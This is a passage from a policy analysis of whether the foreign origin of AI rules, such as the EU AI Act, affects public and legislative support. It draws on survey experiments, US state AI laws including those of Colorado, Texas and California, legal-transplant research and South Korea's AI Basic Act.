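The results so far concern policies associated with adversary countries. Katerina Linos, a legal scholar and political scientist, studied how voters respond when they hear that other countries already have a policy. In *Diffusion through Democracy* (2011), she found that even American voters changed their positions on family policy substantially after hearing about United Nations recommendations and foreign countries' choices. She concluded that foreign examples can move voters towards a policy and so give politicians an electoral reason to imitate it. In *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion* (2013), she extended the argument to health and employment laws.

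Voters can't easily tell whether a politician who promises paid leave for new parents is competent or reckless. If many prosperous countries already have the policy, it probably isn't a wild experiment, so its foreign origin counts in the politician's favor.

Linos also found that voters hear little about policy abroad, and that most of what they hear concerns large and nearby countries. Governments in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, were disproportionately likely to imitate the countries that their citizens followed in the news. International organisations had the most influence where citizens were internationally minded. For AI rules, this suggests that a European precedent might help a politician in Switzerland more than a politician in a country whose news rarely covers the EU. But the findings may not fully apply to AI rules, because family policy offers a benefit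 that voters can picture receiving, and Linos's respondents were not told that paid leave would help a rival win a technological race.

An ally's support can also divide people. *The Competing Influence of Policy Content and Political Cues* examined views of the decision by President Trump and Prime Minister Trudeau to close the US-Canada border to asylum seekers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Right-leaning respondents in both countries supported the policy most. People in both countries changed their views when they learned that the neighbouring country's leader endorsed it, and their reactions depended on how closely that leader's ideology matched their own. Many of them associated the endorsement with a political party as well as a country. An American conservative may similarly infer from the EU's support for a rule what kind of politician favours it.

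### When foreign criticism backfires

*Hostile Forces* (2022), by the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, examines how the Chinese Communist Party handles foreign criticism of human rights abuses, which is closer to a demand than to an example for other countries to copy. He argues that the Party censors some of this criticism but publicizes some of it widely, especially when the critic is a geopolitical rival such as the United States and state media can portray the complaint as an attack on China. People who might have agreed about the abuse then think about the rivalry instead, and can become less likely to want change.

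Rochelle Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) explains why so much criticism between governments is unhelpful. Governments criticise rivals more readily than friends because they have less friendship to lose, although friends would be more likely to listen. A leader who defies a hostile foreign critic can even gain support at home.

A critic tells a country that it has behaved badly, while a legislature that copies an AI law may be admitting only that somebody else wrote one first. Terman's and Gruffydd-Jones's findings therefore apply best to AI rules that come with an accusation or a threat. The American tariff threats against foreign digital rules are of this kind, although they are meant to stop rules rather than spread them.

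### What surveys on AI have measured

No survey experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have presented people with the same AI rule and varied the country it came from. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, a study of the EU and the United States, the political scientist Kulani Abendroth-Dias notes that there is little evidence even on how the public views different types of AI regulation.

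In the largest relevant experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals and chose the one they preferred. The proposals differed at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The third difference is close to one of national origin.

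In the seven countries combined, making safety rather than innovation the aim of a proposal raised the chance that people chose it by 12 percentage points. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large. It appeared in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People who support international cooperation even if it means giving up some sovereignty preferred international rules more strongly.

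These results are evidence against the idea that any rule from outside a country loses support there. They also suggest that people care more about a rule's purpose than about the level of government it comes from. But the respondent's own government would help write an international rule, whereas it would have had no part in writing a borrowed one. Someone who welcomes international rules could therefore still resent a borrowed rule.

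Cheng (2026), in the seminar abstract *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, describes an experiment in which people evaluated an identical AI model that was attributed to their own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. In a separate experiment, messages about technological threats made people feel less positive towards a foreign AI system. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity they attach to it. The abstract reports no effect sizes. People also have better reasons to care about the origin of a model than of a rule, because a foreign model might send their data abroad or contain hidden flaws, while anyone can read the full text of a statute.

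Judging by surveys of trust, labeling a rule as a rival government's would probably do the most damage. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. People who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted all of them more, including the rival. In a Pew Research Center poll in 25 countries, which Combs (2025) reported in *AI anxiety*, people also tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and more of them trusted the EU than the United States or China.

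A person who distrusts Beijing may still approve of a Chinese rule, such as a duty to label synthetic videos. American voters also seem less worried about the rivalry with China than Cruz was. In an April 2026 poll by Change Research, published as *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Respondents had to choose between two options, though, and in a real campaign they would hear many more arguments.

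This would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could describe the duty to write and follow a safety framework in the same words to everyone, but say it came from the respondent's own country, the EU or China, or name no source. They would then tell half of each group that the foreign government had only adopted the rule, and the other half that it was pressing other countries to adopt it too. If origin matters only as much as the choice between national and international rules, the effect would be about three percentage points. The sample would have to be large, because a survey of a few hundred people could easily miss an effect of that size.

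### Why origin hurts some proposals and helps others

The experiments differ in who the foreigners were and in what they were doing, and these two differences account for much of the disagreement.

| Research | Foreign source | What the source did | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, arms control | Rival | Proposed a deal | Support much lower |
| Maoz and colleagues, peace plans | Adversary | Proposed a deal | Ratings lower |
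| Linos, family policy | Other countries and the UN | Set an example or recommended a policy | Voters moved towards the policy |
| Gruffydd-Jones, human rights | Often a rival | Criticised | Sometimes less desire for change |

The rivals in the table all propose or criticise. None simply sets an example, as China does for an American who looks at its algorithm registry. A rival's example may deserve more trust than its advice, since a government that makes its own companies test their models takes on a burden that it would otherwise be recommending only to a competitor. Whether voters notice this difference is unknown.

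The difference between the public and political elites matters less than it first seems. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had higher education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else, and the two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules. But politicians, unlike ordinary respondents, can gain from telling voters where a rule came from, and they choose which origins to mention.

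Cruz's targets were Britain and the EU, which are American allies. The experiments suggest that naming an ally should reduce support for a rule far less than naming a rival. But Cruz presented the Europeans as a threat to American companies and American speech, and their rules as a gift to China. An opponent can make an ally look like an adversary on a particular issue, at least to an audience that already dislikes the ally's politics. In a country where people admire the EU, supporters can instead advertise a bill as European.

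Politicians publicise a rule's foreign source when they expect it to help them, so well-known disputes over origin tend to be the ones where origin matters. For the average AI rule, origin probably matters less than the Cruz letter or the Gorbachev experiment suggests. It should matter most when the rule comes from a rival country that is also demanding its adoption, and when some domestic group would benefit from publicising that.

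### Whether drafters can hide the source

If a foreign label lowers support, drafters might leave it out. The revised Chinese proposal on safety frameworks does something similar by removing a comparison with American developers. In the arms-control study, a plan attributed to unnamed analysts got almost as much support as one attributed to the president. But each participant was given only one label, and no opponent contradicted it. The study did not test how people react when they approve of a proposal and later learn that a rival was behind it.

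A political opponent will often tell people where a rule came from. AI rules leave a long trail of drafts, consultation responses and conference programmes, and the earlier version of the Chinese proposal is still available for comparison. Cruz relied largely on GovAI's own annual report and website, company registers in Britain and Massachusetts, and government press releases, all of which are public.

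He also alleged secrecy, complaining that the Biden administration had not given Congress its agreement with Britain or submitted the AI treaty to the Senate. He wrote that Americans had "a right to know" which foreigners were trying to impose these rules. The law he invoked is about disclosure. If an agent who should have registered has not, opponents can attack that failure without discussing the foreign organisation's advice, which may be legal and even sensible.

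GovAI had published most of what Cruz used against it. That openness didn't protect it, but it limited what he could claim to have discovered. If GovAI had denied its part in the federal guideline, the citations in the draft would have shown the denial to be false, and the story would have been about deceit.

Drafters can acknowledge a foreign source without giving it prominence. They can put the domestic reasons for a rule first, list the foreign examples in the supporting documents and answer truthfully when someone asks. Where several countries have similar rules, they can name all of them. GCSP, for example, finds some form of testing before release in the EU, China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. A list like that makes it harder to call the rule Chinese or European, and Linos's results suggest that it could even win over some voters. It could also backfire with people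 who fear world government more than they fear the EU. Sundeep Waslekar, whose think tank wants countries to agree on a computing threshold for closer scrutiny, seems to expect that objection. He insists that the threshold should serve only to prevent a few extreme risks and should not become centralised global regulation.

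## Whether rewriting a rule in domestic form reduces opposition: the American state laws

Several American legislatures rewrote an AI bill after opponents attacked it, so reactions before and after the change of form can be compared. Some of these bills, which regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, closely resembled the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Others regulate developers of the most capable models and draw mainly on American sources.

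### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI, in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, housing, lending or health care. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use these systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. As Bowen and Lölfing explain in *Patchwork vs Framework* (2026), deployers also had to manage risks, assess each system's impact every year, and give people an explanation, an appeal and a chance to correct their data. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation and followed a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards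 agency.

The Colorado law's resemblance to the EU's AI Act was easy to see. Brookings' *States Are Legislating AI, but a Moratorium Could Stall Their Progress* calls the law "reminiscent" of the Act. Priebe and Riley (2026) write in *Colorado's AI Reset* that Colorado "imported the conceptual architecture" of the Act.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations", and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In a special session that August, legislators moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. A working group appointed by Polis then consulted interested parties for about six months and published a new draft in March 2026.

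By then the federal government had joined the opposition. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 claimed that Colorado's law would make AI systems "produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. The developer xAI sued, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April 2026. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* lists the department's grounds: the law compelled speech, made companies take account of race and sex, and was too burdensome. The department could have raised the same objections to a law that Coloradans had invented themselves. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold, with the state's agreement.

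Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it within two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored the replacement, and a witness from the ACLU of Colorado, a civil-liberties group, testified in favor of it.

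The new law, whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the annual assessments. Deployers must instead tell people when they are dealing with automated decision-making technology, explain its part in an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer human review. Until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing. The vocabulary also changed. News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* reported that "automated decision-making technology" would replace "high-risk artificial intelligence systems".

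Some of this is less of a retreat than it looks. Legislators removed an exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees, so the new law may cover some small firms that the old one spared. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls it "far from a deregulatory measure". Priebe and Riley compare the new duties to California's privacy rules, but not everything in the law is American in origin. Colorado dropped what looked like the EU's AI Act but kept a right to have a person reconsider a machine's decision, which is close to one the EU had put into law years earlier in the GDPR.

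Priebe and Riley think that business pressure and the governor's working group did most to change the law, and that the federal government mainly affected how fast it changed. They also note that the duties Colorado removed were the ones the executive order had criticised most directly. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, then proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the lighter version. That objection is about whether a state may regulate AI in this way at all, so removing the European vocabulary could not meet it.

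### Virginia's vetoed bill

Virginia's HB 2094 largely mirrored the Colorado law, according to Baker McKenzie's *Governor Youngkin Nixes Virginia AI Bill*. The bill passed the state Senate by 21 votes to 19 in February 2025. Thierer (2025) had already described it as "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy" in written testimony that January, *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*. He works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

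The best evidence for that charge is in *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, a February 2025 issue of the technology-policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. It prints passages from the Virginia bill and the EU Act one after the other. Under both, a system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions or does preparatory work for a decision. The wording is nearly identical and the order is the same, which is hard to explain without copying. Colorado's law had only two of these four exemptions, so Virginia's drafters must have looked at the EU text or at another bill that had borrowed from it. But these exemptions, the clearest copying in the bill, made it less burdensome by reducing the range of systems it covered.

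CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* found more such borrowings, mainly of definitions and concepts, and much larger differences in what companies would have had to do.

| | EU AI Act | Virginia's HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Almost 90,000 words | About 6,000 words |
| What must comply | Each high-risk system, and the companies behind it | Only the companies |
| Load on developers | Nine requirements for the system and ten for the company | Two obligations |
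| Load on deployers | Four obligations | Three obligations |
| Maximum fine for breaking high-risk duties | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $10,000 for an intentional violation |

Some of the shared language did not come from the EU. The bill and the AI Act both took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, which had adopted it in 2019, during the first Trump administration. Thierer objected to "consequential decisions" as a vague term of the kind found in the AI Act. According to CSIS, EU negotiators had considered that concept but left it out of the Act, although the bill's definition of it echoes another EU law, the GDPR.

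Opponents also used the comparison with Europe to estimate costs. Hyperdimensional used a forecast that complying with the AI Act would add 5 to 15 percent to a company's AI spending as a rough guide to the cost of the state bills. If CSIS is right about how light Virginia's duties were, the estimate was too high. But Hyperdimensional argued that Americans sue more readily and that most of the state bills would make developers liable for negligence.

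Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. In *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), he called the bill burdensome and rigid, said it would be hardest on small firms, and pointed to existing laws on discrimination and privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged a veto on similar grounds. Youngkin may have shared Thierer's view of Brussels, but he justified the veto without mentioning Europe, even though that argument was available to him.

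### Texas changes its bill

In Texas, the Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709 in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), a critical commentary, said he modelled it on the AI Act and that it put stricter duties on riskier uses. Hyperdimensional adds that the bill borrowed heavily from the EU's list of banned practices. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* objected that it would create a far more powerful regulator than the one in California's SB 1047.

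Capriglione promoted HB 1709 as a "red state model". Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* noted that it was strikingly similar to bills from Democratic states such as Colorado and Connecticut. The domestic, even partisan, label didn't protect a text that still looked European. The R Street Institute responded with *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation*, and Reason's *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution* later described the original as a bad bill "inspired by European tech panic".

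In March 2025 Capriglione introduced a rewritten bill, HB 149. It bans developing or using AI with the intent to incite self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Worse results for one group do not by themselves prove a violation. Public agencies may not use AI to identify people from biometric data without their consent, or for social scoring that leads to worse treatment. Agencies and health-care providers must tell people when they are dealing with AI. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

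The new version required little of most private companies unless they intended harm. Biometric Update's *Texas Charts Independent Path on AI Regulation, Awaits Governor's Okay* attributes the narrower scope to months of negotiation and industry lobbying. The ban on social scoring, one of the best-known provisions of the AI Act, survived but applied only to government. It would have been an obvious provision to cut if the main objection had been that the bill looked European.

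Texas can impose fines of up to $200,000 per violation, twenty times the maximum in the Virginia bill that Youngkin vetoed. Ferraro and Saber (2025) add in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law expands the state's investigative powers, so many private companies may face regulatory review. Businesses seem to have minded routine paperwork for everybody more than heavy fines for deliberate misconduct, though the two states also had different governors and legislatures.

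Some critics still opposed the Texas law. Pluribus News' *Texas Lawmakers Approve Sweeping AI Bill* reported that Thierer predicted a court challenge. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* repeated the group's view that the law could expand government authority at high cost to taxpayers and companies.

### Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

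California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was stricter on the most capable models than the EU's AI Act, according to CSIS's comparison of nine frontier-model texts. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It would also have placed duties on outside auditors. European legislators never considered a shutdown power or duties on computing providers.

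Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency and outside evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main requirement is to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

| Bill | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Safety framework, shutdown capability, customer checks by computing providers, incident reports within 72 hours | Vetoed in September 2024 |
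| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Published safety framework, incident reports, compulsory outside audit | Approved by June 2026 |

Legislators removed duties from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so a developer need only disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. New York legislators cut the same duty from the RAISE Act, along with protection for whistleblowers and a ban on releasing models that pose too high a risk. New York also adopted California's threshold. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the other states moved quickly towards SB 53 once California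 had shown that a bill like it could pass.

### SB 53 beside the EU's Code of Practice

Developers covered by SB 53 and signatories of the EU's Code must both write a safety framework, but the two regimes differ considerably in scope.

| Point | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office |
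| Harms | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, and loss of control, where they could cause mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage | The same kinds of risk, plus large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights |
| Reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
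| Outside evaluation | Optional | Required, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no suitable evaluator is available |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, under the Act |

The EU and California rules differ most in their penalties. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of around $600 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. The difference in thresholds matters nearly as much. CSIS counted three models above California's threshold, from just two developers, xAI and OpenAI. That count probably misses recent models whose developers haven't disclosed how much computing they used, but the European rules still apply to many more models.

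California is stricter than the EU on a few points. It sets a shorter reporting deadline when people are in immediate danger, and it requires developers to publish the framework. Bowen and Lölfing add that large developers must send quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office. Even if SB 53 is the EU's rule in American form, it protects against fewer harms, covers fewer models and carries much smaller fines.

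### Weaker duties or domestic form?

Governors signed four laws that put foreign rules in domestic wording: Colorado's replacement, Texas's HB 149, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Each also required less than the version before it, so these laws are weak evidence that rewording alone reduces opposition.

| | Wording close to the EU AI Act | Domestic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties | Colorado's SB 24-205 (enacted, then replaced before it took effect), Virginia's HB 2094 (vetoed), Texas's HB 1709 (rewritten) | SB 1047 (vetoed), Illinois's SB 315 (approved) |
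| Lighter duties | None | Colorado's SB 26-189, Texas's HB 149, SB 53, the RAISE Act (all enacted) |

"Heavier" here means heavier than similar American bills. Virginia's duties were light compared with the EU's but much like Colorado's. None of these legislatures combined European wording with light duties, so nobody knows whether such a bill would have met as little resistance as the four that passed. Colorado also did not try keeping the annual impact assessments under an American name.

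The technology industry fought SB 1047 hard even though the bill wasn't based on European law, so a strict rule can evidently provoke strong opposition without a foreign model. European wording may still add to that opposition. The comparison with Colorado is loose, because SB 1047 would have burdened a handful of developers and cloud providers, while SB 24-205 affected any bank or employer that used scoring software.

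Companies' reaction to outside evaluation is closer to a fair test of whether a rule's foreign origin causes opposition. They resisted it in California and New York, and also in Europe, where they argued that the Code went beyond what the AI Act required. European companies could not object that the duty was foreign. Since the objections were similar at home and abroad, cost and loss of control explain them better than foreign origin does.

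The strongest evidence that domestic form reduces opposition comes from Illinois, where a demanding rule passed. SB 315 requires an outside audit, and the auditors must report any failure by the developer to comply and can face penalties themselves. CSIS takes such provisions as a sign that some state legislators will go further than EU policymakers. But an equally domestic version of the audit requirement had failed in California and New York a year earlier, so the form can't explain why Illinois succeeded. Timing might explain it. By 2026 SB 53 had made the rest of the bill familiar, and in April Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because of its skill at finding software flaws, which revived concern about dangerous capabilities even in the White House. Local politics may also have mattered. A similar audit clause in a Michigan bill was still at an early stage in June 2026,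 and its progress would help to show whether Illinois was an exception.

The state record gives little support to the idea that domestic wording alone wins acceptance. Opponents used the European label in all three states with European-looking bills, but mostly to mean that a bill was bureaucratic. Mondaq's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Cleaned Up Out of the House*, for instance, describes critics who thought HB 1709 was too much like the AI Act because it would probably be stifling. When legislators cut the duties the bills imposed, much of the opposition went away. The label may still have helped opponents recruit allies. The survey experiments on origin suggest that such an effect would be small for a friendly source like the EU, and a small effect would not be visible in so few cases.

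### Whether the frontier laws were borrowed at all

This comparison assumes that SB 53 and similar laws are rewritten foreign rules, which CSIS doubts. CSIS attributes the similarity to people and companies that worked on both the American and the European texts. Apart from Yoshua Bengio, its best example is the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the EU Code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did many civil-society groups, some funded by the same philanthropies.

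President Biden's executive order and the Seoul commitments both came more than a year before the Code, so California's drafters could have found nearly all of SB 53's content in American orders, company policies and SB 1047.

Two doubts remain. First, shared experts can also spread EU ideas. If someone who has spent months on the EU's Code then advises a state legislator, those ideas may enter the state's bill without anyone copying a sentence. CSIS acknowledges that EU policy may have had some influence. Second, CSIS may have a motive for making the claim. It wants Congress to build on the state laws and tells the federal government not to treat them as imported EU rules, and that advice would be less persuasive if the laws were European. The claim may well be true, but drafts and correspondence would be better evidence for it than a list of people who knew each other.

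The high-risk bills also had a shared network. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought state legislators together to discuss AI policy, and the speakers at one of its events included Rodriguez of Colorado, Capriglione of Texas and legislators from Connecticut and Virginia. Hyperdimensional argues that the Forum's role is largely to help export European technology law to American states, and notes that nearly every legislator on the steering committee of its working group introduced a similar bill. The Forum says it played no part in coordinating them. The four matching exemptions in Virginia's bill also tie its text to the AI Act, and no published comparison has shown a similar link for SB 53.

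If CSIS is right, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't count as successful rewrites, because there was no foreign rule to rewrite. Illinois's SB 315, the only demanding law that passed in domestic form, doesn't count either. That leaves Colorado and Texas, where legislators started from something like the European model but dropped most of its duties along with its wording.

### The federal draft and the White House accord

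Members of Congress have since taken up the state model. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, its frontier-model provisions rest on the same elements as the state laws. It also provides for independent organisations to verify what developers do, an approach recently enacted in Connecticut and Virginia, where Youngkin had vetoed HB 2094 a year earlier. The draft would block the states' own laws on AI development for three years.

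The bill has a patriotic American title, but it would also give companies that dislike dealing with several state laws a single national one in exchange for accepting these duties. If industry supports the bill, that bargain will be at least as likely an explanation as the title.

The White House chose a less binding approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

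Outside auditors had been among the most disputed parts of the bills in California and New York, but companies accepted them in the Washington accord, which has no legal penalties. The accord's auditor may well have a narrower job than the one in Illinois. Still, this suggests that companies in the states objected less to having an auditor than to being legally required to hire one.

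## Whether the purpose survives when the form is copied or changed

A rule may face little opposition because it requires little, as with the White House accord, so a country that borrows one also needs to know whether it still serves its purpose. The broadest evidence covers whole legal systems, most of them borrowed in the nineteenth century. In AI law, the most useful case is South Korea, which adopted the outline of the EU's AI Act and then changed much of its effect through regulations.

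### The transplant effect

In the late 1990s a group of economists around Andrei Shleifer at Harvard argued that a country's economy depended partly on whether it had received English common law or French, German or Scandinavian civil law. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) examined whether the way the law had arrived mattered more, using the same 49 countries.

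Ten of the 49 countries, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their legal order largely at home, and the other 39 had received theirs from abroad. Berkowitz and colleagues called a receiving country receptive if its lawmakers had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan counts as receptive because its lawmakers adapted what they borrowed. They drafted codes on French lines, then chose a German model and left room for local custom. Australia counts because British settlers already knew English law when they brought it with them. The study does not consider whether the Aboriginal peoples knew it. Colombia meets neither condition, and its lawmakers copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. The study classed 11 of the receiving countries as receptive and 28 as unreceptive.

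The outcome they measured was "legality", meaning how well legal institutions work. Their index combines 1980 to 1995 ratings of court efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts.

Receptive countries scored about as high on legality as those that had written their own law. In unreceptive countries legality was lower by 70 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how far countries typically lie from the average. Having French law lowered it by 48 percent of a standard deviation. With ratings from 1997 and 1998, the figures were 87 percent for unreceptive countries and 35 percent for French law. This is the transplant effect, in which imported law works worse where it was neither adapted nor already familiar. The effect also made countries poorer, but only indirectly, by weakening their legal institutions. Berkowitz and colleagues estimated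 that Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had received its law in a receptive way.

The study defines adaptation broadly. Lawmakers who compare several foreign models and then adopt one almost unchanged have still adapted it, because they made an informed choice. The study therefore supports understanding a foreign rule before adopting it more than it supports rewriting the rule in domestic form. It tentatively advises borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on legal information and training before adopting the law.

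The evidence on adaptation also comes from very few countries. Only six of the 11 receptive countries count as receptive because they adapted the law, and two of those, Italy and the Netherlands, were already familiar with it, which leaves Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan. Three of the other receptive countries, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, received large numbers of British settlers, who brought money, skills and political connections as well as knowledge of English law. The researchers also classified the countries long after it was clear which ones had prospered, which could have influenced their decisions on borderline cases.

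Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, criticises the earlier research that supplied Berkowitz and colleagues' sample and many of their ratings. Most countries have mixed several legal traditions, so assigning each to a single legal family leaves out a good deal. A later study in the same line of research, for instance, treats South Korea's commercial law as German and its bankruptcy law as English. She also distrusts reducing a court system to a number, such as 9.25 for Canada's judicial efficiency and 4 for Turkey's. Her objections to legal families apply less to Berkowitz and colleagues' main finding, which concerns how countries acquired their law, but that finding still depends on the ratings.

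South Korea is among the 28 unreceptive countries because Japan imposed its codes there during colonial rule. Yet *Developing Development Theory* counts South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the leading economic successes of modern history, and criticizes theorists of law and development for paying them too little attention. The transplant effect is an average over many countries, and a bad start evidently doesn't determine how a country's institutions turn out.

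### Isomorphic mimicry

A government can have good law and still lack the courts and inspectors to apply it. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term isomorphic mimicry for a state's adoption of the outward form of a working institution without its capability. The term draws on biology, where looking like a venomous snake may protect a harmless one. A government can benefit in a similar way if lenders and foreign partners reward it for what they can easily check. Building an inspectorate that can enforce a statute takes years, compared with months to pass the statute itself.

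Berkowitz and colleagues' figures show this gap. The researchers compared how well written law protected investors in each group of countries. On an index of creditors' rights, the unreceptive countries averaged 2.58, the receptive ones 1.91 and the countries with home-grown law 2.00. On shareholders' rights, the averages were 2.89, 3.27 and 3.00. None of these differences is statistically significant. Ratings of courts and officials nonetheless showed weaker institutions in the unreceptive group, which a reader would have had no reason to expect from the statutes.

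These averages don't show why the gap arose. Some governments may have wanted to impress outsiders, and others may have meant to enforce the law but lacked the money or judges to do so. The reason is equally unclear in Russia, which imported the most sophisticated company law in the former Soviet region. Shareholders there still suffered systematic violations of their rights. Private firms can also adopt a legal form in name only. In early twentieth-century China, many called themselves limited liability companies while remaining unincorporated family businesses.

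### Why South Korea followed the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act took full effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of how it came about. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the science ministry against the EU model in 2021 and later chaired a group whose draft amendments became the prototype for the government's own list. His account is well informed, but he has a side in the dispute.

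Park thinks the Ministry of Science and ICT had two reasons to follow Europe. It wanted a law quickly, partly because the Korean public tends to blame the government after an accident if there was no law with penalties. It also wanted authority. The EU's AI Act is horizontal, meaning it applies one set of duties across many industries, and a similar Korean law would give one ministry a say over hospitals, banks and railways. The part of the ministry in charge of AI descends from the telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its powers from the post to phone networks and then to internet platforms.

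Activist groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, wanted an EU-style law because they thought it would protect fundamental rights. They also wanted the EU's bans on certain uses of AI, but didn't get them. According to Park, ministry officials suggested informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the AI industry, and had to include regulation to win over the activists and progressive legislators.

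The clause that delayed the bill most came from the government's own 2019 AI strategy. The ministry wanted the law to state that companies could introduce AI first and face regulation later. Activists attacked the clause, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended in 2023 that legislators delete it. That bill lapsed in 2024 when the parliamentary session ended. The next assembly removed the clause, merged 19 bills into one and passed the result on 26 December 2024. Park himself objected to the EU model because it overlapped with existing laws and imposed duties that didn't suit the uses they covered. His account therefore shows little sign of a backlash against the rules for being foreign, and the European features seem to have won the bill some votes.

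A second foreign source was Canada's AI and Data Act, part of a larger bill called C-27. Park says the Canadian act had a serious influence on the Korean law and supplied the term "high-impact AI", a central category in it. Korean legislators replaced the EU's term, "high-risk", with "high-impact" when they merged their own bills in November 2024. The Canadian bill died without being enacted on 6 January 2025, 11 days after the Korean vote. The Korean provision on the most powerful models drew partly on California's vetoed SB 1047.

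The chair of the legislature's judiciary committee admitted that the text might be incomplete and said an amendment could fix it later. The committee that had prepared the text also oversees broadcasting, a much more heated subject in Korean politics. Of its 20 members, 11 were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology.

### How the regulations changed whom the law protects

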